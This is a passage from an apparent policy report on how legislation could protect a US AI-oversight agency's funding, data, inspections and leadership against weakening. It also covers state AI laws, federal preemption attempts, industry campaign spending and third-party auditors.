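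The bill was moving through reconciliation, the same procedure later used to cut the CFPB's funding. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal broadband money. Any state that took the new funds would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. A compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law on artists' voices, collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the provision.

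That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. Even so, the vote supports the theory that legislators prefer to weaken regulators where few people are watching. The ban had passed the House inside a huge budget bill, but hardly any senators would defend it once they had to vote on it separately and by name.

| Date | Attempt | State rules affected | Outcome |
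|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | Enforcement of most AI laws | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Language that Republicans hoped to attach to other legislation | Enforcement of AI laws | Left out of the year's defence bill |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws the administration considers burdensome | Signed 11 December |
| June 2026 | Discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Became the FRONTIER Act |
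| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New rules on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee as of September |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | Under negotiation at the time |

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). After the attempt failed, Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the commerce secretary to list the laws the administration considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An order can't displace a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But it can make a legislature hesitate, because the state may have to pay for a lawsuit and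 lose a grant before a judge rules.

The June 2026 draft was more limited than the ten-year ban. It applied to laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, not to laws on how people use one, and it would have replaced the state rules with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act is narrower still. Its preemption section targets laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It does not preempt general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, or protections for minors. Attorneys general in states that opt in could enforce the federal duties.

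Supporters of a single federal rule have a sound case. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect regulate the whole country, and if two states' rules conflict, the company may be unable to comply with both. Differing state rules hurt small developers most because they have the fewest lawyers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave the example of California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data from start-ups and open-source developers as well as large laboratories. Federal testers can also work with classified information about weapons, which most state agencies never see. Obernolte argued that a clear federal framework would promote innovation and keep the United States ahead.

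Opponents mostly accept the value of uniform rules but question whether the federal protections on offer justify preempting state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk in the same article, but said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the July version's tighter drafting but objected that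 whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

Federal preemption of pesticide labels at least left EPA in place to approve each label. If Congress preempted state AI laws and then underfunded the new under secretary, companies would face neither state nor federal regulators, and the states could not fill the gap without another act of Congress. In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further. Letting states exceed the federal standards would limit the damage if the federal regulator later weakened, though companies would lose much of the uniformity they want.

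### Money in elections

The AI industry now spends heavily to influence who gets elected to vote on these bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group favours a national framework over state rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

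The companies don't all want the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, so one of the main critics of preemption also helps direct campaign money. *The New York Times* reported the same month that Meta had set aside about $65 million for state races. All these figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, and the final totals will be higher.

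Anthropic's one gift was twice CAISSI's annual funding from Congress, and Leading the Future raised more than twelve times that funding in its first five months. This spending doesn't prove influence, since donors often back candidates who already agree with them. The gun and funeral industries got much of what they wanted from Congress with far less money because the people regulation would have helped weren't paying attention. AI safety has attracted much more public attention, which may reduce the effect of the money. The Federal Election Commission still has no quorum to police the spending.

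### Europe and Britain

The European Union has given its AI regulator the legal powers that CAISI lacks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 staff by 2025. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models, and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work for the Commission.

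European legislators have acted more openly than American ones usually do. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for most such uses, and legislators agreed to a delay. They had a fair reason, because the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready. By the test of duty and means, the delay is closer to control than to weakening, like the postponed pesticide reviews. It carries the same risk that one extension will lead to another. The AI Office is not independent of the Commission, whose leaders decide its staffing and answer to governments that want European AI companies to grow.

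Britain's AI Security Institute looks more like CAISI on paper. The government set it up in 2023 without a statute, inside what is now its science and technology department, and it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. But it has about eight times CAISI's money and publishes much of its research. Departments get budgets for several years at a time, and Parliament doesn't attach American-style riders to them. A minister could still shrink the institute without Parliament changing any law.

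## How could an AI agency's statute protect its money, data, inspections and leadership?

An AI agency with its own statute would be harder to close than CAISI, which exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary. But no Congress can stop a later one from amending or repealing a statute, so an AI law can only make weakening the agency slower, more difficult and more visible to the public.

An agency can also lose its funding and close while its statute remains in force. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science, then defunded it in 1995. Congress never repealed the office's statute. Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, which concerns the government's own use of AI, argues that a statute is harder to undo or defund than an executive order,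 but is "not a panacea".

Two general clauses would make later limits on the agency more visible. The first would provide that a later law changes the statute only by doing so expressly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has such a clause. It can't bind a later Congress, but courts use it as a guide to what that Congress meant, so a vaguely worded rider would be less likely to cancel one of the AI agency's duties by implication. The second clause would let any member object to a provision that limits the agency, which would force a separate vote on it. Congress did something similar in 1995 for bills that impose large unfunded costs on states. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on enforcing state AI laws suggests how much a separate vote can matter.

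### A levy that Congress doesn't vote on each year

To give the agency its own income, a statute must order the companies to pay, put the money in a separate fund, and let the agency spend from that fund without further approval. Many "fee-funded" agencies lack that spending power.

A levy of 0.01 percent on the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would raise about $74 million, more than seven times CAISSI's $10 million and close to the British institute's budget. That estimate uses the 2026 spending plans that Fortune (2026) had reported by October, which came to roughly $740 billion.

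Capital spending is a poor base for a real levy, though, because it includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "AI-related development expenditures" fits better because it applies to whoever develops the model. If the covered developers spent $150 billion a year under that definition (an invented figure), a rate of 0.05 percent would raise $75 million. The definition also counts spending on security and evaluation, which a levy should exempt to avoid taxing safety work.

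The CFPB's experience also suggests that the statute should set the levy by formula, so that a hostile director can't request zero funding, and let unspent money accumulate for the next director. The statute could make the levy fall automatically whenever Congress cuts the agency's spending. A cut would then save the Treasury nothing, which would make it harder to pass through reconciliation, the route Congress used against the CFPB in 2025.

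An ordinary rider wouldn't apply to the levy, but one covering "this or any other Act" probably would. House precedents treat that broader wording as legislation, so members can object to it unless the House has waived its rule against legislating in appropriations bills.

New York has already enacted a levy on large AI developers. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay pro rata shares of the office's costs and may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the charge was not in earlier versions of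 the bill or in California's law. The compromise that added it removed much else from the bill, including a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

The New York levy specifies who pays, but the legislature must still approve the spending. The state's constitution allows no payment from state funds without an appropriation, which lasts at most two years. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, doesn't define "pro rata", so the department will have to decide whether to base shares of the levy on revenue, computing power or something else.

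### Reports in more than one place

ATF held its trace data, so Congress could easily restrict access by forbidding ATF to share them. An AI statute can avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish some information themselves. Both New York's law and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to post their safety frameworks on their own websites and publish a report with each new model. A rider on the AI agency's spending wouldn't affect either duty.

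Reports of accidents and dangerous test results are harder to protect, since some contain details that would help an attacker. The best protection is for another government to hold copies. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. New York's law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, but the developer must then send the state a copy at the same time as it reports to the federal government. If Congress later ordered the federal agency to stop collecting reports or to destroy its files, the state would still have its copies. Quebec had no copy of Canada's long-gun records when the federal government destroyed them.

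Each extra copy could leak, so the copies should hold reports and test results but not model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it.

New York is much weaker on publication. It exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, but only with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. ATF's trafficking statistics have the same limitation. New York's office may have to leave out most of the detail because there are so few companies to keep anonymous.

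A better default would require the agency to publish each report within, say, 60 days, unless it found in writing that a particular passage would expose a trade secret or help someone cause harm. New York has a similar rule for companies' own documents. A developer may redact them, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A statute could also set an expiry date for redactions, because a training method that is a valuable secret in 2027 may be common knowledge by 2029.

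### Inspectors who are already there

An AI statute could tie inspections to events instead of a fixed schedule. The agency would gain access whenever a company was about to release a model, began using a powerful new one internally, or reported a serious incident. A company that released five models in a year would get at least five inspections, and the law would set no maximum. The agency also wouldn't have to spend time on companies where nothing had changed, the way ATF has to at explosives stores.

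The event must not depend on the company's own interpretation. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring software for bias, but lets each employer judge whether its software "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" a human decision. Just Security describes a Cornell University study of 391 employers in which fewer than 5 percent had posted an audit, and the researchers blamed that discretion. A release date or an amount of computing power leaves less room for argument than a company's opinion of whether a model is dangerous.

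The statute also needs to give inspectors a legal basis for access. Gun dealers must admit inspectors without a warrant partly because the government has long regulated their trade closely, but it has no such history with AI companies. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry. But the Court said a judge may issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the employer broke the law. An AI statute could authorize the same kind of warrant, or make access a condition of releasing a model.

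The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and stations inspectors at power plants full time. It began this practice in the late 1970s and expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The company must give these resident inspectors free office space and the same access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC reassigns resident inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

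A nuclear inspector can see a leaking valve while walking through a plant, but little about a dangerous model is visible in an office. A resident inspector at an AI developer would therefore need accounts on the company's systems, with permission to read test results, incident logs and records of internal use. Two residents at each of eight developers would cost $4.8 million a year, assuming $300,000 a person. That is about half of CAISI's budget but under 7 percent of a $74 million levy.

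Resident inspectors don't always prevent serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the damage was developing. The use of resident inspectors also rests mainly on the commission's rules and policies, which a later commission can change. Legislators who wanted an AI agency to keep resident inspectors would have to require them in the statute.

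### Keeping someone in charge

The statute could have a career deputy take over automatically when the agency's head leaves. Dodd-Frank contains a similar clause for the CFPB, but it did not work the first time it was tested. When Richard Cordray resigned as director in November 2017, he made Leandra English the deputy director so that she would succeed him. President Trump instead appointed Mick Mulvaney under the Vacancies Act, and a federal judge declined to remove Mulvaney.

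A firmer clause would state that it is the only way to fill the vacancy and that the Vacancies Act does not apply. It would also require the deputy to be a career official with at least a year in the post, so that a departing director couldn't pick a successor on the last day. This would keep the agency running, but a president could still dismiss the head and might test how far civil-service laws protect the deputy.

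If the agency had a commission, a holdover provision would let members stay after their terms expired until successors arrived. Among existing boards, members of the National Labor Relations Board leave on the day their terms end, members of the Merit Systems Protection Board may stay up to a year, and members of the Federal Election Commission may stay indefinitely. Ellen Weintraub's term there ended in 2007, eighteen years before Trump fired her. Holdovers prevent sudden gaps, but they also let a president and the Senate delay choosing successors.

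The statute can also let the quorum shrink with the membership. At the FTC, a majority of the commissioners then in office is enough. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute lets two members act, but only for six months after the commission falls to two, which is why it had no quorum during the toy recalls of 2007. An AI commission's statute could omit the time limit. But if the quorum shrinks with the membership, a president could fire every member except one ally, who could then write rules alone. A fixed quorum would at least prevent that rulemaking.

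### Deadlines with consequences

A court can enforce a statute that says an agency "shall" act by a set date, but it has almost nothing to enforce if the statute says "may". New York's office "may" adopt rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require its under secretary to issue three sets within 180 days. But deadlines don't guarantee action. EPA missed its pesticide deadlines for decades, and the usual consequence was that old products stayed on sale.

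In 1984 Congress ordered EPA to write standards for treating hazardous waste before companies buried it, and barred untreated waste from landfills if EPA missed the deadlines. Lawyers call this kind of provision a hammer. Companies that might have profited from delay now needed the standards to keep using landfills, and EPA issued the last big group on the final date, in May 1990. An AI statute could similarly include a strict set of rules that would apply if the agency missed its deadline, until it issued its own.

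The same idea protects an agency's budget if companies can't operate without the agency. Slaughterhouses can't legally run without federal inspectors. In March 2013, when automatic budget cuts threatened to send those inspectors home, meat companies lobbied to keep them at work, and Congress found $55 million to pay for it. A rider that cuts such an agency's funding hurts the industry it regulates. Opponents of horse slaughter have used this effect deliberately by getting Congress to stop paying for horse inspections, without which nobody can sell the meat.

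A bill that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced in September 2025 would give AI oversight some protection. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers that didn't take part couldn't release their models, even as open source, and would owe at least $1 million a day for violations (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). But developers would only have to cooperate with the programme, not get the department's approval, before releasing a model. If Congress defunded the programme and the department stopped making requests, a developer could probably argue that it was complying.

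The default when an agency misses a review deadline matters more than the deadline itself. If a release goes ahead whenever the agency is too short of staff to object, companies gain from keeping it understaffed. If the release has to wait, companies lose, but so does everyone who would have benefited from the model, and the agency could block a good product by doing nothing. A compromise would be to allow the release of an unexamined model to a limited number of users until the tests were finished.

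### Five options against five attacks

The table shows whether each option holds against the tools described in earlier sections. An option "holds" if opponents would have to amend the agency's own statute, or do something equally open, to get the same result.

| Option | Rider on a task | Data ban | Inspection cap | Vacancy | Budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy the agency can spend without a yearly vote | Partly: reaches it only if written to cover other acts | Fails: money gives no right to collect or publish | Fails: pays for inspectors but not for extra visits | Partly: staff are paid, but an acting head may refuse to spend | Holds against a yearly bill, not against reconciliation |
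| Required reports, published, with copies elsewhere | Partly: companies still publish, but the agency can't check | Partly: old copies survive, new reports may stop | Partly: reports arrive without a visit | Holds: companies publish without anyone's signature | Partly: reports arrive, with fewer people to read them |
| Access at each release, with resident inspectors | Fails: the rider covers the inspectors' working hours | Partly: inspectors see problems but can't keep or share records | Partly: a cap on visits doesn't clearly cover someone who never leaves | Holds: career staff stay at their desks | Fails: Congress can cut the posts |
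| Career deputy, holdovers, shrinking quorum | Fails: any leader must obey the rider | Fails: same reason | Fails: same reason | Holds, though a president can still fire the head | Fails: a leader can only ask for more |
| Deadlines with a strict default | Partly: the agency stops, but the default binds companies | Fails, unless the default is publication | Partly: a cap delays releases that need an inspection, so companies may oppose it | Holds: the default needs no decision | Partly: missed deadlines hurt companies, which may defend the budget |

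A vacancy is the easiest attack to prepare for, because a law can keep reports, inspections and defaults going while the top job is empty. A ban on collecting data is the hardest, because a later Congress can always forbid an agency to collect something. The statute can at most preserve data that others already hold.

The options also depend on one another. If resident inspectors' salaries come from the annual appropriations bill, a rider or a budget cut could stop their work. A levy would protect them from both, at least until Congress wrote a broader rider or amended the levy. If the drafters could get only two of the five options, the levy and the required reports would probably give the most protection, because the levy would fund the other options and the reports would still work if the agency stopped functioning.

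### What the published proposals protect

Few of the proposals combine these features.

| Proposal | Money | Who receives incident reports | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers pay the office's costs | The state office, within 72 hours | The superintendent of financial services |
| June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus licence fees from auditors | The federal centre, within 15 days, and state attorneys general who opt in | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints |
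| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Only narrow fees | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints |
| House Science Committee's bill for CAISSI | $20 million a year authorized | No required reports | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints |

The June draft had stronger funding provisions than the July bill that replaced it. Its authorization came on top of fees from licensing auditors, according to ArcaMax. It also set terms for incident reports, including a 24-hour limit when someone's life is in danger, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the July bill dropped the authorized money, the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale and most of the fees.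 The bill creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", which seems right for the text as introduced, although the sponsors could still add what is missing.

The House Science Committee's (2026) bill has the shortest deadline, giving the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the centre. But it leaves testing voluntary, so the new centre would have few powers to protect.

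Senator Mark Warner of Virginia's Secure A.I. Development Act would instead make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights at least 21 days before release, and would fine violators at least $100,000 for each day they kept the model available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Because each release would trigger this duty, a yearly cap would be hard to apply. The NSA also has a far larger budget than CAISSI and strong support in Congress, so a rider against its work would be harder to pass. The drawback is that an intelligence agency publishes very little.

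Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (2026) is one person's proposal, but it has the most ambitious structure, a self-funding commission of seven members with fourteen-year terms and the power to certify frontier models. The terms resemble those of Federal Reserve governors, and if they were staggered, one would end every two years. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, long terms offer little protection, because the president could probably fire all seven members of a body that certifies models.

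### Reasons to leave the agency exposed

All of these protections would work just as well for a bad agency. If the AI regulator became captured, or used its powers to punish companies the president disliked, the levy would still fund it and the strict default would still bind its targets. Defenders of riders could say that this is when Congress needs a quick way to intervene.

Congress could guarantee the agency's funding and its access to reports while keeping the power to overturn any rule by an open vote. A cap on the levy that funds the agency would limit its growth. Congress could also require regular outside reviews without putting an expiry date on the agency's legal authority. A law that expires has to be renewed, and the renewal gives every opponent a bill to amend, as the FTC found in 1980. Congress would still lose real control, because if it disliked how the agency spent the levy,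 it would have to pass a new statute, possibly over a veto.

Detailed statutes also go out of date quickly in a field that changes this fast. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its computing threshold every two years, but only to decide whether to raise it. Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets no numerical threshold and instead covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition won't go out of date, but companies can dispute whether their models meet it. The statute should probably set the duties, the funding and the right of access, and let the agency raise or lower the technical thresholds after public comment. Hard deadlines are also risky, since an agency with 180 days to write its first rules may write poor ones.

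Asterisk favours spreading power over AI beyond the executive branch, but acknowledges that this can slow a later administration trying to bring in good policy quickly. Having many people or institutions hold copies of the agency's data and requiring separate votes in Congress have the same drawback.

Companies could also gain leverage over an agency they fund. With only a handful of frontier developers, one might supply a third of the budget. If that company halved its spending in a slump, and so its fee, the agency would lose a sixth of its income, perhaps just as the company was cutting its safety staff. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public in 2004, so a slump is plausible. Averaging each company's spending over three years would make the drop in income more gradual, and the FRONTIER Act already measures spending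 over that period to sort developers into tiers.

A levy is safer than a fee for each approval, because a company owes the same amount whether or not the agency approves its model. If the law gives the job to only one agency, companies also can't shop for a more lenient regulator, as savings banks did before 2008. Developers would still lobby over the rate, and they could fairly ask how the agency spent their money. But CAISI already depends on developers for the models it tests, which it can't get without their consent.

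## Would states, courts and outside auditors make AI oversight harder to weaken?

Even with every safeguard in its statute, an AI agency would still answer to one president and one Congress. If states, courts and private auditors could also act, a spending rider or a firing in Washington would stop only part of the oversight. Asterisk compares such a system to an aircraft that can still land after an engine fails, and argues that lawmakers should write AI laws knowing that their allies will not always be in power.

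Cases involving older regulators offer some evidence that other institutions can make oversight harder to weaken. New York's attorney general took up the Capital One case after the CFPB dropped it, and a Milwaukee jury made a gun shop pay two wounded police officers without ATF's secret trace data. But each of these alternatives can also fail, and Congress can often cause the failure.

### Illinois orders an audit

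Illinois followed California and New York in regulating frontier developers, and became the first state to require an outside audit. Its bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company may forbid note-taking and copying or insist that the auditor read the material on its premises. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially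 followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, lists any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

A federal rider can't stop any of this, because the state pays its own staff and the companies pay the auditors. No official has to license the auditors, so a lack of licences couldn't hold up the audits, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. But this also means that nobody vets the auditors. If an audit is a sham, the remedy is for the state attorney general to sue the developer for at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which is little for a company with revenue in the billions.

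One section of the Illinois act could let a weakening of federal oversight weaken the state's oversight too. If a federal rule on incident reports and audits is at least as strict as the state's, Illinois can designate it, and developers may follow it instead. New York would still get a copy of each incident report in that situation, but Illinois doesn't ask for one. If Congress then barred the federal agency from collecting reports, Illinois might have none until it withdrew the designation. The act does make a breach of the federal rule a violation of state law, so the attorney general could enforce the rule after federal officials had abandoned it, if someone told the state about the breach.

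Preemption is the larger danger for the three state laws, since one clause in an act of Congress could override them all. The FRONTIER Act already contains such a clause.

### A pilot with no promised money

Connecticut chose a voluntary trial, which Governor Ned Lamont signed into law on 27 May, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five private bodies to check AI models between July 2027 and June 2030. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check for and what level of risk is acceptable.

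A developer that passes gains one legal benefit. If someone sues it over an injury or property damage that its model caused, it can show the court that a state-approved body had verified the model. It can't use the verification to defend itself against state enforcement, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, by the Connecticut business association CBIA, lists the pilot as a source of uncertainty for developers.

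The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations". If the legislature provides little money, the department can legally run a token programme, so the legislature would not need a rider to weaken the pilot. The act uses the same phrase in directing the attorney general to work with a non-profit organization on bringing in technical help.

Most state attorneys general lack staff who can evaluate AI products. Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of experts, based at the FTC, that states and courts could call on. The network would help, but Congress could defund it in any year, and the president can now fire the commissioners who would oversee it. A state that wants a dependable backup would have to pay for its own experts or share them with other states.

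### A worker's route to court

Most whistleblower laws protect workers who report that someone has broken the law. An engineer who discovers during testing that a model has a dangerous ability may have no violation to report, because few federal laws cover AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would also protect workers who report a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

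A worker whose employer retaliated would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department had issued no final decision after 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal district court. Congress set the same time limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for employees who report fraud at public companies.

The whistleblower bill's time limit would let workers go to court even if the agency never answered their complaints. That solves the problem that defeated Thomas Bean, who couldn't go to court because ATF had no money to reject his application for gun rights. If a rider barred the Labor Department from handling AI complaints, a worker would have to wait six months but could still sue.

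A hostile department could instead reject complaints quickly, as Asterisk concedes. A hasty decision within 180 days would prevent the worker from taking the case to district court. The worker might still appeal, but appeal judges usually accept an agency's findings of fact. The department would at least have to issue a decision in its own name, which others could criticize.

The bill protects people who report a danger, but someone else still has to deal with it. Illinois's act protects safety staff who report to the state's emergency agency or attorney general, as well as those who report to a federal authority. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

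### Lawsuits and the gun makers' shield

People harmed by an AI system can already sue under ordinary state law. The Illinois act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights in place. A private suit doesn't depend on an agency's budget, and it can force a company to hand over internal documents. But suits usually come only after someone has been hurt, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay the victims.

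Congress can also bar a class of lawsuits. Starting in the late 1990s, more than thirty cities and counties sued gun makers and dealers over the cost of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which passed the Senate 65 to 31 and the House 283 to 144. The act bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products, and required courts to dismiss the pending ones.

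The gun industry had a serious case for the act. A gun that works as designed is a legal product, its maker doesn't choose who misuses it, and the cost of defending dozens of suits could have ruined small companies even if they had won them all. Some of the cities that sued also hoped judges would impose restrictions that legislatures had refused to pass. By the test of duty and means, the act was control, because members changed the law openly and their votes were recorded by name.

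The 2005 act had a greater effect because Congress had just limited what ATF could learn and publish about dealers. Lawsuits might have made up for some of that lost scrutiny, but the act barred most of them.

Despite the shield, victims can still sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation helped to cause the harm. The families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook used this exception, together with Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices, to win a $73 million settlement in 2022 from the insurers of Remington, the bankrupt maker of the rifle used in the shooting. Several states have since written laws to fit the exception.

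A federal AI draft of June 2026 would have protected licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Without such protection, small auditing firms might refuse the work, since one mistake could bring claims far larger than they could pay. But the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that would make a careless auditor more careful.

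Congress may not need to pass an immunity law to shield AI developers from some lawsuits. In *Durnell*, EPA's approval of a label was enough to defeat a cancer patient's claim that Monsanto should have warned him. If a federal agency began to approve AI companies' warnings, developers could try the same argument. If it succeeded, it would also weaken Connecticut's pilot, because the pilot's only reward for developers is evidence to use in lawsuits.

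### Congress's own experts

A Congress with its own technical staff would depend less on agencies and lobbyists to tell it what AI systems can do. The Office of Technology Assessment did this work for other technologies from 1972 until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, chose its studies. The office published about 750 of them. Its last full-year budget was about $22 million, more than twice what CAISSI gets now.

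Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was easy to cut because it had few defenders outside Washington. Some conservatives also resented its work, including a 1984 paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Supporters of closing the office argued that universities, think tanks and Congress's other support agencies could give the same advice. The balanced board helped the office's reputation with both parties, but its money came from an annual spending bill, so Congress was able to close it through a single one.

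The GAO later took on some of this work and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive the old office in 2023. A revived office could tell members before a vote which tests or inspections a proposed rider would end, making it harder for them to say later that they hadn't known. It would be safe from a president who disliked its findings, but it would depend entirely on the legislature it advised.

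### Auditors whom the president can't fire

The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling strengthened the argument for private auditors because it let presidents fire the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) begins with the usual reasons for using auditors, that they can pay technical experts more than the government does and change their methods faster. He adds that auditors are better insulated from politics, and gives two examples from 2026 of what direct control by officials can look like.

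In February, Anthropic rejected certain contract terms from the Defense Department. In response, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities, and announced that military contractors could do no business with it. A federal court blocked these measures. In June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to them, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the models entirely. Anthropic said the order included no explanation of the security concern.

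Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reason to worry about models that could help hackers, but objects that officials acted alone, without published standards, and seemed to single out one company. Auditors would be harder to direct this way, because a president can't fire an auditing firm's leaders by letter and could influence the firm only occasionally, for example when its licence came up for renewal.

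An auditor wouldn't have prevented either action, because Hegseth and Lutnick used procurement and export powers that would stay with the government. Wilf-Townsend's narrower claim is more convincing. If an independent body had already tested the models and published the results, the public could have compared them with the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's defence. Independent results would also help if a future administration favoured one developer and ignored its failures.

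### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors behave comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 it has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board had the power to decertify dishonest auditors, but in practice factories could shop for a lenient one. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

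Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half at random to the new rules:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
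- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings at unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
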